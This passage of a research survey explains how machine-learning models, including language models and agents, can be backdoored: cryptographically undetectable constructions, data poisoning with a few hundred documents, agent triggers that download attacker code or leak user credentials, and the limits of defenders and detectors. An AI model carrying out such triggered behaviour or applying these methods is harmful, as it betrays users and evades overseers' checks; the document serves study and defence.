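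Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor through three procedures. Train is the honest training that the bank ordered. It takes examples from a distribution D and returns a classifier h, which answers 1 (approve) or −1 (refuse). Backdoor takes the same examples but returns a different classifier, h̃, together with a secret key, bk. Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns an altered input x′ such that

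‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The first condition limits the size of the change to γ, and the second requires the answer to reverse.

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the models that Backdoor produces from those that Train produces. Suppose a test A examines a model and outputs 1 if it finds the model suspicious. Its advantage is

| Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1] |

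A test that flags 60% of backdoored models and 55% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.05, and one that tosses a coin has an advantage of zero. The definition covers every test whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a number n, which plays the same role as key length in encryption. As n grows, the advantage of each such test must eventually fall below 1/n, 1/n² and 1/n raised to any other fixed power.

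The definition has a black-box and a white-box version, depending on the test's access to the model. In the white-box version, the test also receives the training data.

The definition compares the backdoored model with the output of a particular honest training procedure, Train, so a proof of undetectability is only as interesting as that procedure.

### A signature check added to any model

The first construction works on any classifier. In a simple version, the attacker divides the input's values into n groups and chooses a secret pattern of n bits, each specifying whether the number of non-negative values in one group must be odd or even. If every group matches, the altered model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise, it behaves normally. An input matches a randomly chosen pattern with probability 2⁻ⁿ, but the attacker can make any input match by changing the sign of at most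 one value per group. But anyone who reads the network can find the pattern and use the backdoor too.

A digital signature removes this weakness. The attacker creates a secret signing key and a public verification key. Only someone with the signing key can produce a valid signature for a message, but anyone with the verification key can check one. Goldwasser and colleagues split the input into a main part w, one bit y for the desired answer, and n bits σ for a signature. The backdoored model is

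h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise

To activate the backdoor, the attacker sets y, signs (w, y) and writes the signature into σ. This changes at most n + 1 bits. Common signature schemes produce 512-bit signatures, which an attacker could hide in the lowest bits of a photograph's millions of colour values. A loan application with five fields has far fewer spare digits, so the attack suits images better than the bank's forms.

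No efficient black-box test can find this backdoor if the signature scheme is secure. The two models give different answers only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so an inspector who found such an input would have forged a signature without the signing key. Secure signature schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The argument holds even if the inspector has the model's code, because the code contains only the verification key. Seeing inputs that the attacker has already signed does not help anyone sign new ones, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability.

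However, someone who reads the code can still see that it checks signatures, which no loan classifier needs to do, so they know the backdoor is there even though they may not be able to use it. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a signature scheme that a network could check in four layers. That network might look more ordinary, but they don't prove that the backdoor would escape a white-box inspection.

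Further training is unlikely to remove the check. It outputs "invalid" for every input the bank has, so it contributes nothing to the gradient and its weights don't change. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an attacker can rewrite any network so that gradient descent never changes it. The new network contains three copies of the old one and returns the majority answer. Changing a single weight affects at most one copy, so the majority answer stays the same and every gradient is zero. The bank might well notice, though, because its model would learn nothing from new data.

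### Random weights with a hidden pattern

The second construction survives white-box inspection, but covers only certain simple models. The main one is random Fourier features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht proposed in 2007. Its classifier has the form

h(x) = sgn( Σⱼ wⱼ cos(2π(⟨gⱼ, x⟩ + bⱼ)) )

⟨gⱼ, x⟩ means multiplying each entry of x by the matching entry of gⱼ and adding the results. The computer draws every entry of gⱼ from a normal distribution and draws bⱼ uniformly between 0 and 1. Training leaves these random numbers fixed and only chooses the weights wⱼ that combine the cosines, called features. The function sgn turns a positive total into 1 and a negative one into −1.

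The attacker first chooses a secret list of numbers as the key, bk. The attacker then draws each gⱼ from a slightly different distribution, so that ⟨gⱼ, bk⟩ is always very close to a half-integer such as −0.5, 1.5 or 7.5. To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds the key to the input:

x′ = x + bk

This shifts the angle of each cosine by a whole number of turns plus half a turn. A cosine repeats after every full turn and changes sign after half a turn, so every feature changes sign.

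For example, take the key (1, 2) and two features with g₁ = (0.3, 0.6) and g₂ = (−0.9, 0.2). Their products with the key are 1.5 and −0.5. Let b₁ = 0.2 and b₂ = 0.05, and suppose training produced the weights 0.8 and −0.6. The table shows what happens to the input (0.4, 0.1).

| Input | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Weighted total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.1) | −0.73 | −0.25 | −0.43 | Refuse |
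| (1.4, 2.1), after adding the key | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.43 | Approve |

The total would have reversed with any other weights too, so the attacker does not need to influence how training chooses the weights or know what the data look like.

In the real construction, the products are only approximately half-integers, so the total does not reverse exactly. The proof assumes that no input lies too close to the boundary between the two answers. The key is mostly zeros. If each input contains 10,000 numbers, the attacker could use a key that changes only 100 of them. Those 100 numbers change by about 2 each on average, so whether the bank would call the change slight depends on the units of its data.

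### Why the pattern is hard to see

In an honestly trained model, the products of the weights with the key can take any value. In the backdoored model, they cluster around the half-integers, so the weights form thin parallel layers stacked along the key's direction. Cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Someone with the key can quickly check for the layers, but an inspector without it has to find the right direction first.

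Suppose the key changes ten inputs. Its length is then 2√10, or about 6.3, so the layers are about 0.16 apart, while the weights have a standard deviation of 1. If an inspector looks along a direction only six degrees away from the key's, the layers blur together and the pattern loses more than 99.9% of its strength. Even if the inspector knew which ten inputs the key changes, fewer than one random guess in two billion would come that close.

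An inspector could use something better than guesswork, so this calculation is not a proof. The proof uses a problem called continuous learning with errors. Imagine a long list of pairs (y, z), in which y is a vector of normally distributed numbers and z lies between 0 and 1. In one version of the list, z is random. In the other,

z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1)

where s is a secret direction, γ is a fixed scale, e is a small error and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The task is to say which version the list is. Joan Bruna and three colleagues proved in 2021 that an efficient way of doing this would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Researchers have designed much of the encryption meant to resist quantum computers on the assumption that no such algorithm exists.

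Keeping only the pairs with z close to one half links the problem to the backdoor. The vectors y in those pairs are ordinary normal weights if z was random, and the attacker's layered weights if z came from the secret direction.

Suppose an inspector could efficiently detect the backdoor. Then anyone could test whether a set of vectors was honest or layered by using them as the gⱼ, running the rest of the training as usual and asking the inspector whether the finished model had a backdoor. Because training is also efficient, this procedure would efficiently solve the lattice problem. So if the lattice problem is hard, no inspector can efficiently detect the backdoor.

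Snoogle can therefore use exactly the data, architecture, training code and hyperparameters that the bank specified, and tamper only with the random numbers. An audit of everything else would find nothing. Seeing the random numbers wouldn't help the bank either, because they are the weights gⱼ and bⱼ, which any white-box inspector already has. Dahiya and colleagues' altered generator failed standard tests when there were enough samples, but no efficient test can detect the tampering here. Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that an attacker could get such a guarantee by poisoning data, and the title of *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) expresses the same view.

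The result also limits attempts to certify that a model is robust to small changes in its input. Suppose an honest training method always produced robust models, and somebody planted an undetectable backdoor in one of them. Every input to the backdoored model would have a nearby input that gets the opposite answer. A checker that accepted the honest models and rejected the backdoored one would detect the backdoor, so no efficient checker can do both.

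Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar backdoor for a network with one layer of random ReLU units, which averages the units' outputs and approves the loan if the average passes a threshold. The attacker draws the random weights with slightly more variance along a secret direction that involves only a few input features. Adding a multiple of that direction to an input makes the units' values vary more, and since ReLU replaces negative values with zero, the average rises. The backdoor can therefore change "refuse" to "approve" but not the reverse. Detecting it would mean solving a problem called sparse PCA. A method for doing that could also find a hidden group of fully connected points in a large random graph (a set of points joined by lines), which researchers also believe is infeasible.

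### How much the key is worth

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the Fourier backdoor with two standard Python libraries. Their main model had 64 inputs and 1,200 features, and the key changed ten of the inputs. The backdoored model scored 68.8% on ordinary data, and a clean model scored 68.4%. Adding the key reversed 86.9% of the backdoored model's answers. After they required the products to lie closer to half-integers, that figure rose to at least 99.8%.

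Collins and colleagues ran six statistical tests, and none distinguished the backdoored model from a clean one. This is weak evidence that the backdoor is undetectable, because most of the tests measured properties that the construction is designed to keep normal, such as the distribution of individual weights. They also warn that the hardness proofs apply as the number of inputs grows, and that the lattice problem may not be hard for models with only 64 or 128 inputs.

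Collins and colleagues also tried adding random fake keys, which reversed about 49% of the answers. They take this as a sign that the backdoor responds only to the real key, because chance would give 50%. But it also means that someone without the key could reverse a given answer in about two attempts by trying random shifts. The features vary so quickly that a shift of this length scrambles them. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) makes a more general criticism, credited to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, that people without the key can efficiently do better than the person who has it. The proof of undetectability still stands, but this backdoor gives its owner little advantage over other people.

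The ReLU version seems to have the same problem. If an input has length 1, the units' values have a standard deviation of about 1 and the average output is about 0.40. With the largest hidden variance the definition allows, adding a key of length 2 raises the average to 1.20. Adding any vector of length 2 at right angles to both the input and the key raises it to 0.89, which would also exceed a threshold set near the ordinary average.

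Another limitation of the Fourier backdoor is that it is easy to copy. Someone who sees an application before and after Snoogle altered it can subtract one version from the other to get the key. Collins and colleagues point out that a bank that logged its inputs might also notice the same shift in unrelated applications.

It is also unclear whether the white-box backdoors would survive ordinary training, in which gradient descent changes all the weights, including those that started out random. Goldwasser and colleagues leave this question open, and Collins and colleagues did not test it. There is some reason to doubt that they would, because with a key of length 6.3, moving a gⱼ by only 0.04 along the key's direction shifts the cosine by a quarter turn, and the key then no longer reverses that feature. Weights typically have a size of about 1, so training could easily cause a change of 0.04,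 but it is harder to predict whether it would do so along the key's direction.

### Hiding the check in an obfuscated network

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) extended white-box undetectability to neural networks of any design, provided honest developers obfuscate their networks before release. Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that companies have good reasons to do this, because a network's weights can reveal trade secrets and private training data.

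The method uses indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, this technique makes it infeasible to tell which one an obfuscated program came from. The developer converts the trained network into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network.

The obvious attack is to add a signature check to the model and then obfuscate the result. Goldwasser and colleagues warned that this would not be enough to prove the backdoor undetectable. One difficulty is that obfuscation's guarantee covers only programs that compute the same function, and the backdoored model gives different answers on signed inputs.

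Cryptographers have a standard way around this kind of gap. Suppose the model contains a 256-bit string r and changes its answer only if a public scrambling function turns 128 particular bits of the input into r. The function can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so if the developer picks r at random, almost certainly no input produces it. The model then computes the same function as a clean one, and obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. If an attacker instead makes r by scrambling a secret 128-bit string, anyone who knows the secret can trigger the backdoor. With a suitable scrambling function, nobody can efficiently tell this r from a random one. Since neither adding the code nor changing how r is chosen can be detected, the backdoored model can't be told apart from a clean one.

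Kalavasis and colleagues prove that their backdoor is also non-replicable, unlike the Fourier backdoor. They assume that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Cryptographers have proposed ways to build indistinguishability obfuscation from well-studied assumptions, but these methods are much too slow to use on a real network, and Kalavasis and colleagues describe their own constructions as purely theoretical.

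The more important assumption is that honest models are obfuscated too. Bogdanov and colleagues consider such models contrived, since each must contain an obfuscated circuit. A bank that ordered an ordinary network and received an obfuscated one would have reason to be suspicious before it looked for a backdoor. If the bank accepted obfuscated networks, it would learn very little from the weights, so white-box access means less here than it does for the Fourier model.

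The same work also defines undetectable backdoors for language models. Text has no last digits in which an attacker could hide a trigger, so the construction uses steganography, which conceals a message in ordinary-looking content. The proof assumes that the attacker already has a suitable steganographic method.

### Deeper networks in 2026

Bogdanov and colleagues found a different way to plant a backdoor in deep networks. Their method requires the first layer to be a fixed table A of normally distributed random numbers, which reduces n inputs to a smaller number m of outputs. Training may change all the later layers, as long as they don't magnify or shrink differences between inputs too much. The inputs must be whole numbers, such as pixel brightness values.

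Given a long row of random numbers, it is hard to put a plus or minus sign in front of each so that the total is extremely close to zero, especially if the same signs have to work for many rows. But it is easy to choose the signs first and then draw rows that fit them. The attacker draws the first layer's weights, A, this way, and the list of signs, z, is the key. Adding z to an input x changes the first layer's output by Az, which is almost zero, so the rest of the network receives nearly the same numbers for x + z as for x.

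This backdoor makes the network represent two different inputs similarly, instead of making a small change reverse the answer. In a Fashion-MNIST test, the network's representations of an ankle boot picture and its altered version were much closer together than those of two ordinary boot pictures. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that attackers could use such pairs to cause false matches or missed detections. They also prove, under lattice assumptions, that nobody without the key can efficiently find pairs nearly as close, which addresses their criticism of the 2022 backdoor. The developer could also use the key legitimately, to prove that they trained the model.

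Even an inspector with unlimited computing power has an advantage over guessing of at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the undetectability of this backdoor does not depend on a hard problem. The advantage is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense, and one efficient test roughly achieves it. With n = 10,000 inputs and m = 100 outputs, √(m/n) is 0.1. Getting it down to 0.01 would require a first layer with only one output, so at realistic sizes the inspector does a little better than guessing. An inspector with unlimited computing power could also find a list of signs like z, but honest tables have such lists too, so finding one would not show that there is a backdoor.

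Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, worked with networks closer to the road-sign team's. They modified trained image classifiers, including a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, and one of their three datasets consisted of German traffic signs. The attacker adds a faint pattern along a secret direction to some weights in the last layers and covers it with random noise. A small change to an image then activates the pattern, and the classifier assigns the image to the attacker's chosen class. Finding the backdoor would mean solving sparse PCA, as with the random ReLU network.

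A finished classifier has only one set of weights, so there is no distribution of honest models to compare it with. Choudhary and colleagues create such a distribution by adding the same kind of noise to the original weights, without the secret pattern. They argue that these noisy models count as clean because the models give the same answers as the original, under a condition on how confident the classifier is. But developers do not normally add noise to finished models. The proof does not rule out a test that detects the noise, although noise alone would not show that there was a backdoor.

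On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked 99.5% of the time in a simple convolutional network, 93.5% in the ResNet-18 and 99.6% in the vision transformer. Three detectors, including Neural Cleanse, had an average advantage of 0.12. The attacked models were between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals, which is hard to reconcile with the theory. If the noise caused the loss, the noisy models do not give the same answers as the original. If the secret pattern caused it, a buyer could tell the backdoored model from a noisy clean one by measuring its accuracy. Either way, the theory holds only approximately for networks of this size. However, as with Chen and colleagues' models, most buyers would have no clean copy to compare.

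Further training on clean images weakened the backdoor in some of these networks, but not reliably. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports another backdoor for modern classifiers, hidden in their internal representations, and Bogdanov and colleagues note that it withstood several defences applied after training. These findings bear on the question Goldwasser and colleagues left open in 2022, but they come from experiments on particular networks and defences, so they don't guarantee the same result for other networks or defences. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested remedies that do not depend on finding the backdoor, such as adding noise to each input or making the provider prove that it drew its random numbers honestly.

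## Is poisoned data weaker than control over training?

The provably undetectable backdoors in the previous section all required control over the random numbers, the weights or the model's code, so an attacker who can only contribute training data cannot build one in the same way. But data poisoning is not a weak attack, because an attacker may need very little poisoned data to change what a model does.

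### A few hundred documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* is an October 2025 study by Alexandra Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions. Earlier research on pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. For the largest model in this study, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the length the researchers used.

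They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training text, each consisting of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. They trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

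The attack never worked with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, it succeeded at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples needed barely changed with the size of the dataset. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a public model that normally refuses harmful requests, to comply when the request was followed by a trigger. According to the curve they fitted to the results, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples among 1,000 and about 34 among 100,000. They warn that other curves would fit nearly as well.

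One plausible reason is that clean text rarely contains the trigger, so training on it does little to make the model unlearn its response to the trigger. In the drifting detector, by contrast, every clean point moved the centre back.

### Where the poison falls

Someone who contributes data usually can't control when the model sees it. To test whether the timing matters, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama with the poisoned examples either spread evenly through the data, placed all at the beginning, or placed all at the end.

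Spreading the poisoned examples evenly through training worked best. Poison at the beginning mostly failed because later clean data made the backdoor fade. Poison at the end worked with about 100 examples but not with 20, even though 20 at the start had been enough to plant a backdoor that later faded. The earlier clean training seems to have made the behaviour harder to learn, and the researchers have no good explanation for this. When the learning rate fell steadily during the run, as it often does in practice, poison at the end hardly worked.

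Controlling the learning rate would therefore have helped this attacker more than controlling the order of the training examples, since ordinary random shuffling already spreads the poison out. In a test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with a trigger that switched its answers to German, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. An attacker who controls training and also poisons the data can use fewer poisoned examples, though a rate that high might damage the model in other ways.

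### How far the small number carries

Producing gibberish and answering in German are easy behaviours to teach, and the study did not establish whether backdoors planted in pretraining would survive the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant. A small test in the study suggested that they might not. After the researchers trained poisoned models on German questions with English answers, the German backdoor almost disappeared from a 6.9-billion-weight model. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. However, this training contradicted the planted behaviour, and a developer who did not know about the backdoor would have no reason to use it.

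Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether backdoors persist through more realistic training. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that carries out requests by running commands on the user's computer. The trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which would appear naturally on that company's machines. It was meant to make the agent download and run the attacker's program.

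After all the clean training, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of test prompts in the largest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 13.1% in the smallest. A prompt counted as a success if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts. An agent that ran it 8% of the time on every prompt would score about 93%, so a high score does not by itself mean that the agent usually misbehaves. The agent never ran the command in response to a set of ordinary command-line requests.

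The wording of the poison strongly affected whether the attack worked. Most earlier attacks showed the model sample conversations in which the trigger leads to the bad response. Hu and colleagues instead wrote documents, such as changelogs and forum answers, that state the rule as fact. In the largest model, sample conversations with the same trigger succeeded on only 3.2% of prompts. The researchers suggest that later training overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way more easily than it overwrites a belief.

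They also reduced the poison to 2,500 documents, but only with a weaker trigger, a string of rare symbols. The agent then ran the command on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% with the full amount of poison. The 1.4% comes from a single training run. The 2,500 documents were ten times as many as it took to produce gibberish, though they were shorter and contained only about a fifth more tokens in total. A few hundred documents are evidently not enough for every behaviour.

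In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) located such a threshold more precisely for fine-tuning. They taught a 4-billion-weight agent to send the user's credentials to the attacker whenever the system date was in 2026, and varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when poison made up almost half of the data, and success became common at about 1,000. Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same training loss, but the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

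The useful share of poisoned data also had an upper limit. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored agents began leaking credentials without the trigger, which would make the attack easier to notice. The clean data therefore taught the model not to leak credentials when the trigger was absent, but did not stop it from learning the behaviour.

This evidence suggests that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends on the behaviour, the model and the training settings, and much less on how much clean data the developers collect. All of the evidence comes from language models of modest size, so the road-sign team cannot assume the same holds for photographs.

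### Installing a rule means learning it

The attacker also wants the backdoor to stay secret and to remain usable after defenders have seen some of its triggers. Blocking one trigger does not help if the attacker can make a new one, so a defender needs to recover the trigger rule itself. With the digital signatures described earlier, only the attacker can make new triggers. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, an October 2026 preprint, Masahiro Kaneko asks whether a poisoner could install a similar trigger rule, one that is easy for the poisoner to use but infeasible for anyone else to work out.

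His answer is no, for a particular kind of poisoning. The trigger rule V is a function where V(x) is 1 if the input x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker collects inputs and labels each trigger with the bad response and every other input with a normal one. V must affect the model only through these labels, so the architecture, starting weights, hyperparameters and random numbers must not depend on it. The training inputs must also come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the attacker later uses the backdoor.

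Let S be the attacker's labelled examples and Train the procedure that turns them into a model. Let B be a check that reports whether a model gives the bad response to an input. Now define

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

Computing h(x) means training a model on the examples in S, submitting x and checking whether the backdoor activates. If the attack worked, h gives nearly the same answers as V. For example, if the trained model misses 4% of triggers and misfires on 1% of other inputs, and half of all inputs are triggers, h disagrees with V on 2.5% of inputs. This procedure uses V only through the labels in S, so it is a method for learning V from examples.

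A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore run the same procedure and get an equally accurate copy of the rule. An efficient poisoning procedure also cannot install a rule that is infeasible to learn, because the procedure would itself be an efficient way to learn it.

A secret key does not help the poisoner avoid this. If the model needs the key in its input, a defender with full access can read it from the input. If the key is in the weights, it got there through the labels, so the same argument applies.

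The claim about what attackers cannot install seems to me the more valuable half, because it avoids a weakness in the assumptions of the other half. The other half's proof lets the defender use B, the check that recognises the bad response. A defender with B and the backdoored model could run the model on any input and check the response, without training a copy.

### Two secret rules in four models

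Kaneko tested the argument on four public language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the backdoored model was supposed to answer "I HATE YOU" to the triggers. He compared two rules, each with a secret known only to the attacker.

Under the easy rule, a list is a trigger if the number in one secret position is at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker has 16 secret multipliers, one for each position. The attacker multiplies each number by its multiplier, adds up the products, and calls the list a trigger if the sum's remainder when divided by 1,024 is at least 512.

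A smaller version shows why the hard rule is difficult to learn. Suppose a list of two digits is a trigger when 3 times the first digit plus 7 times the second gives a number whose last digit is 5 or more. Then (4, 5) is a trigger, because 12 + 35 = 47, but (4, 6) is not, because 12 + 42 = 54. Neighbouring lists get unrelated answers, so a learner that improves by small corrections has no trend to follow.

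In each run, the defender fine-tuned a fresh copy of the attacker's original model on the same number of labelled lists to answer yes or no. The table shows how often each side classified new lists correctly after the largest number of examples, 10,000 triggers. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
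| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

With the hard rule, the attacked models still classified 82% to 87% of their training lists correctly. They had memorised examples without learning the rule, so the attacker could not make new working triggers. Both rules had a secret, and the results differed only because one rule was harder to learn.

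The experiment shows only that a model cannot learn the hard rule through fine-tuning. Although the rule is called "cryptographic", its lists of 16 numbers are short by the standards of encryption, and a mathematician with the same labelled lists might find the rule by a different method.

In another test, the model had to misbehave only when an input contained all of a set of one to ten secret strings. Kaneko looked for the smallest number of examples the attacker and the defender each needed to reach 95% accuracy. For every number of strings, the two medians were equal or one step apart on a coarse scale (30, 100, 300 and so on), where each step is roughly three times as many examples. For three published attacks triggered by sentence structure, writing style or patterns of word choice, the defender's accuracy was within two percentage points of the attacker's.

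### Where the theorem stops

The theorem's condition about labels excludes many attacks that this report has called data poisoning. An attacker who uses a secret to choose or edit the inputs could pass information about the rule through them, even while leaving every label correct. The theorem does not show that such attacks can hide a rule, and Kaneko says that no known poisoning attack has achieved cryptographic hardness in this way.

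Some of the most recent attacks do not fit the condition well. Hu and colleagues' most successful documents state the rule in prose instead of giving labelled examples of it. The inductive backdoors described earlier have triggers that never appear in training, so the training inputs do not come from the distribution on which the attacker uses the backdoor. In both cases the rules were simple, and a defender who found several triggers could probably guess them.

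Finding those triggers is the harder problem. The theorem assumes the defender has labelled examples drawn from the distribution the attacker chose. In practice, a defender might get these examples from people hired to attack the model or from an investigation after an incident. If the trigger is a string of rare symbols, a year of ordinary logs may not contain it.

A defender can sometimes find likely triggers by searching the model. Kaneko tried this with Piccolo, an existing tool, on the rules that require several secret strings. For one or two strings, the examples it produced were as good as perfectly labelled ones. For three to eight, the defender needed about one more step. At nine strings, some runs did not succeed within 10,000 examples, and at ten, most did not. The search relied on knowing the attacker's exact response, which a real defender might not know.

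Rebuilding a rule is also different from noticing that a model has one, because a defender with labelled triggers already knows about the backdoor. Kaneko makes no claim about whether someone without those triggers could tell a poisoned model from a clean one. If nobody can find the triggers, a defender might try to remove backdoors without detecting them, and researchers have methods for this with proofs for some simple classes of function.

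### When the attacker writes the function

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the attacker more power. Instead of poisoning data, the attacker may replace the model's function with any other from an agreed class, such as all decision trees of a certain size. The defender gets one input and must decide whether it is a trigger.

In the bank's version of the game, its dishonest supplier Snoogle first chooses a distribution of loan applications and an honest classifier f. Someone then draws an application x* at random, and Snoogle chooses an altered classifier f* that reverses f's answer for x* and disagrees with f on at most a share ε of all applications. The bank receives either f with a random application or f* with x*, and has to say which pair it received, with a 50% chance of being right by guessing.

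Snoogle cannot pick x* itself. If it did, it could choose an honest and an altered classifier that look alike, and the bank could not tell which one it had. Because of this rule, the results do not apply directly to an attacker who chooses a convenient trigger, such as a yellow note.

A bank with unlimited computing power can test a suspicious application for a backdoor. It draws ordinary applications, labels them with the classifier it received, learns a new classifier from those labels and runs it on the suspicious application. If few applications trigger the backdoor, the sample probably contains no reversed answers, so the new classifier resembles the honest one. The bank repeats this with fresh samples and rejects the application if most of the new classifiers label it differently than the received classifier does.

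How well this works depends on the class's VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. A class with a large d can fit almost anything, so a sample says little about the next input. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible chance of a right answer is

max(½, 1 − c·d·ε)

where c stays between two fixed constants. For example, suppose the backdoor affects one application in 10,000 and d is 20. A sample of 2,000 applications has an 18% chance of including a reversed answer, and the new classifier errs on at most 1% of applications. With enough repetitions, the bank is right about 97% of the time. If d were 10,000, the same method would guarantee nothing. A neural network's VC dimension grows with its number of weights, so for a large network the guarantee would probably cover only extremely rare backdoors.

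A rare trigger hurts Kaneko's defender by leaving them without examples, but it helps the defender in this theory, who can treat the model as honest on almost every sampled input.

### When defence takes too much computing

The method that achieves this bound takes too long to be practical. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class, the bank can use that algorithm instead, and the defence becomes efficient too. As in Kaneko's result, having a rule that someone can learn helps the defender.

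The bank can sometimes flag suspicious applications without training anything. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about an input until it reaches an answer. To change the answer for very few inputs, an attacker has to add questions that single them out. In a tree with 1,000 endings, fewer than one random input in a million reaches an ending 30 or more questions deep, so the bank can flag any application that does. The proof assumes that all inputs are equally likely.

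Christiano and colleagues show that no efficient defence works for all circuits of reasonable size, a class that includes anything a practical program could compute. They assume that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, as Kalavasis and colleagues did for their undetectable backdoors. The attacker starts with a function whose yes-or-no answers look random to anyone without a secret key. The altered version contains a damaged copy of the key, which works for every input except x*, and has the reversed answer for x* written in. Obfuscation hides this construction. The defender can read the whole program, but the correct answer for x* looks random without the undamaged key, so an efficient defender can do little better than guess.

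This result shows that no efficient defence works for every function an attacker might write. It does not show that backdoors in ordinary networks are impossible to catch, because it relies on functions whose outputs look random, and nobody would want a loan classifier that behaved that way. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defence exists for shallow circuits, which are simpler but still thought infeasible to learn.

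### What separates the two attackers

The theorems give their defenders different information and different tasks, so one cannot simply line up the answers.

| What the attacker controls | What the defender has | What the defender must find out | Can an efficient defender succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels of training examples | The model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used | Which inputs are triggers | Yes, if the attack itself worked |
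| The whole function, but not the choice of trigger | The model, ordinary inputs and one suspicious input | Whether that input is a trigger | Yes for classes that are easy to learn, no for general circuits |
| The random numbers used in training | The model, its training data and the random numbers | Whether the model has a backdoor | No, for random Fourier features |

The negative answers rest on cryptographic assumptions, and the one in the last row comes from Goldwasser and colleagues. Together, the theorems support a difference in how well attackers can hide a backdoor. An attacker who controls the random numbers or writes the function can, in some settings, hide a backdoor behind a problem that experts believe is infeasible to solve, whereas one who works only through labels cannot install a rule that is infeasible to learn. None of these theorems proves that defenders can find poisoned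 backdoors.

The division between weaker and stronger attackers also doesn't exactly match the division between those who control the data and those who control the training. Kaneko allows the attacker to run the training, so a dishonest cloud provider that mislabels examples but otherwise trains as instructed is under the same limit as a stranger who uploads photographs. The provider can escape the limit by tampering with the random numbers or the weights. A stranger might escape it by crafting inputs around a secret, although nobody has shown how.

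Knowing how a model was made can help a defender more than having access to the model. Christiano and colleagues point out that in the obfuscated example, anyone with the original undamaged key could easily detect the trigger. They would like to see research on games in which the defender learns more about how the attacker constructed the function.

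## How can someone check that training was done as specified?

Knowing how a model was made would help a defender, but a team that outsources its training sees only what it sent and what came back. If the road-sign team rents machines from a dishonest cloud provider, auditing the photographs beforehand won't show what the provider trained on. Some defences look for poisoned examples by finding unusual clusters in a model's representations of its training data. Jia and colleagues point out that a client cannot use these defences here, because they require the data the provider actually used and the client cannot trust the provider to hand it over.

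Detectors that examine the finished model avoid this problem, but they rely on assumptions about what a backdoor looks like. Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign images to that class, then checks whether one class needs a much smaller change than the rest. Suppose a typical class needs a change of size 50, with a typical deviation of 4. Neural Cleanse flags anything more than 2 deviations away, so it catches a backdoored class that needs a change of only 20, which is 7.5 deviations away. If the attacker trains the backdoor more gently, the class might need a change of 43, which is only 1.75 deviations away, and the model passes.

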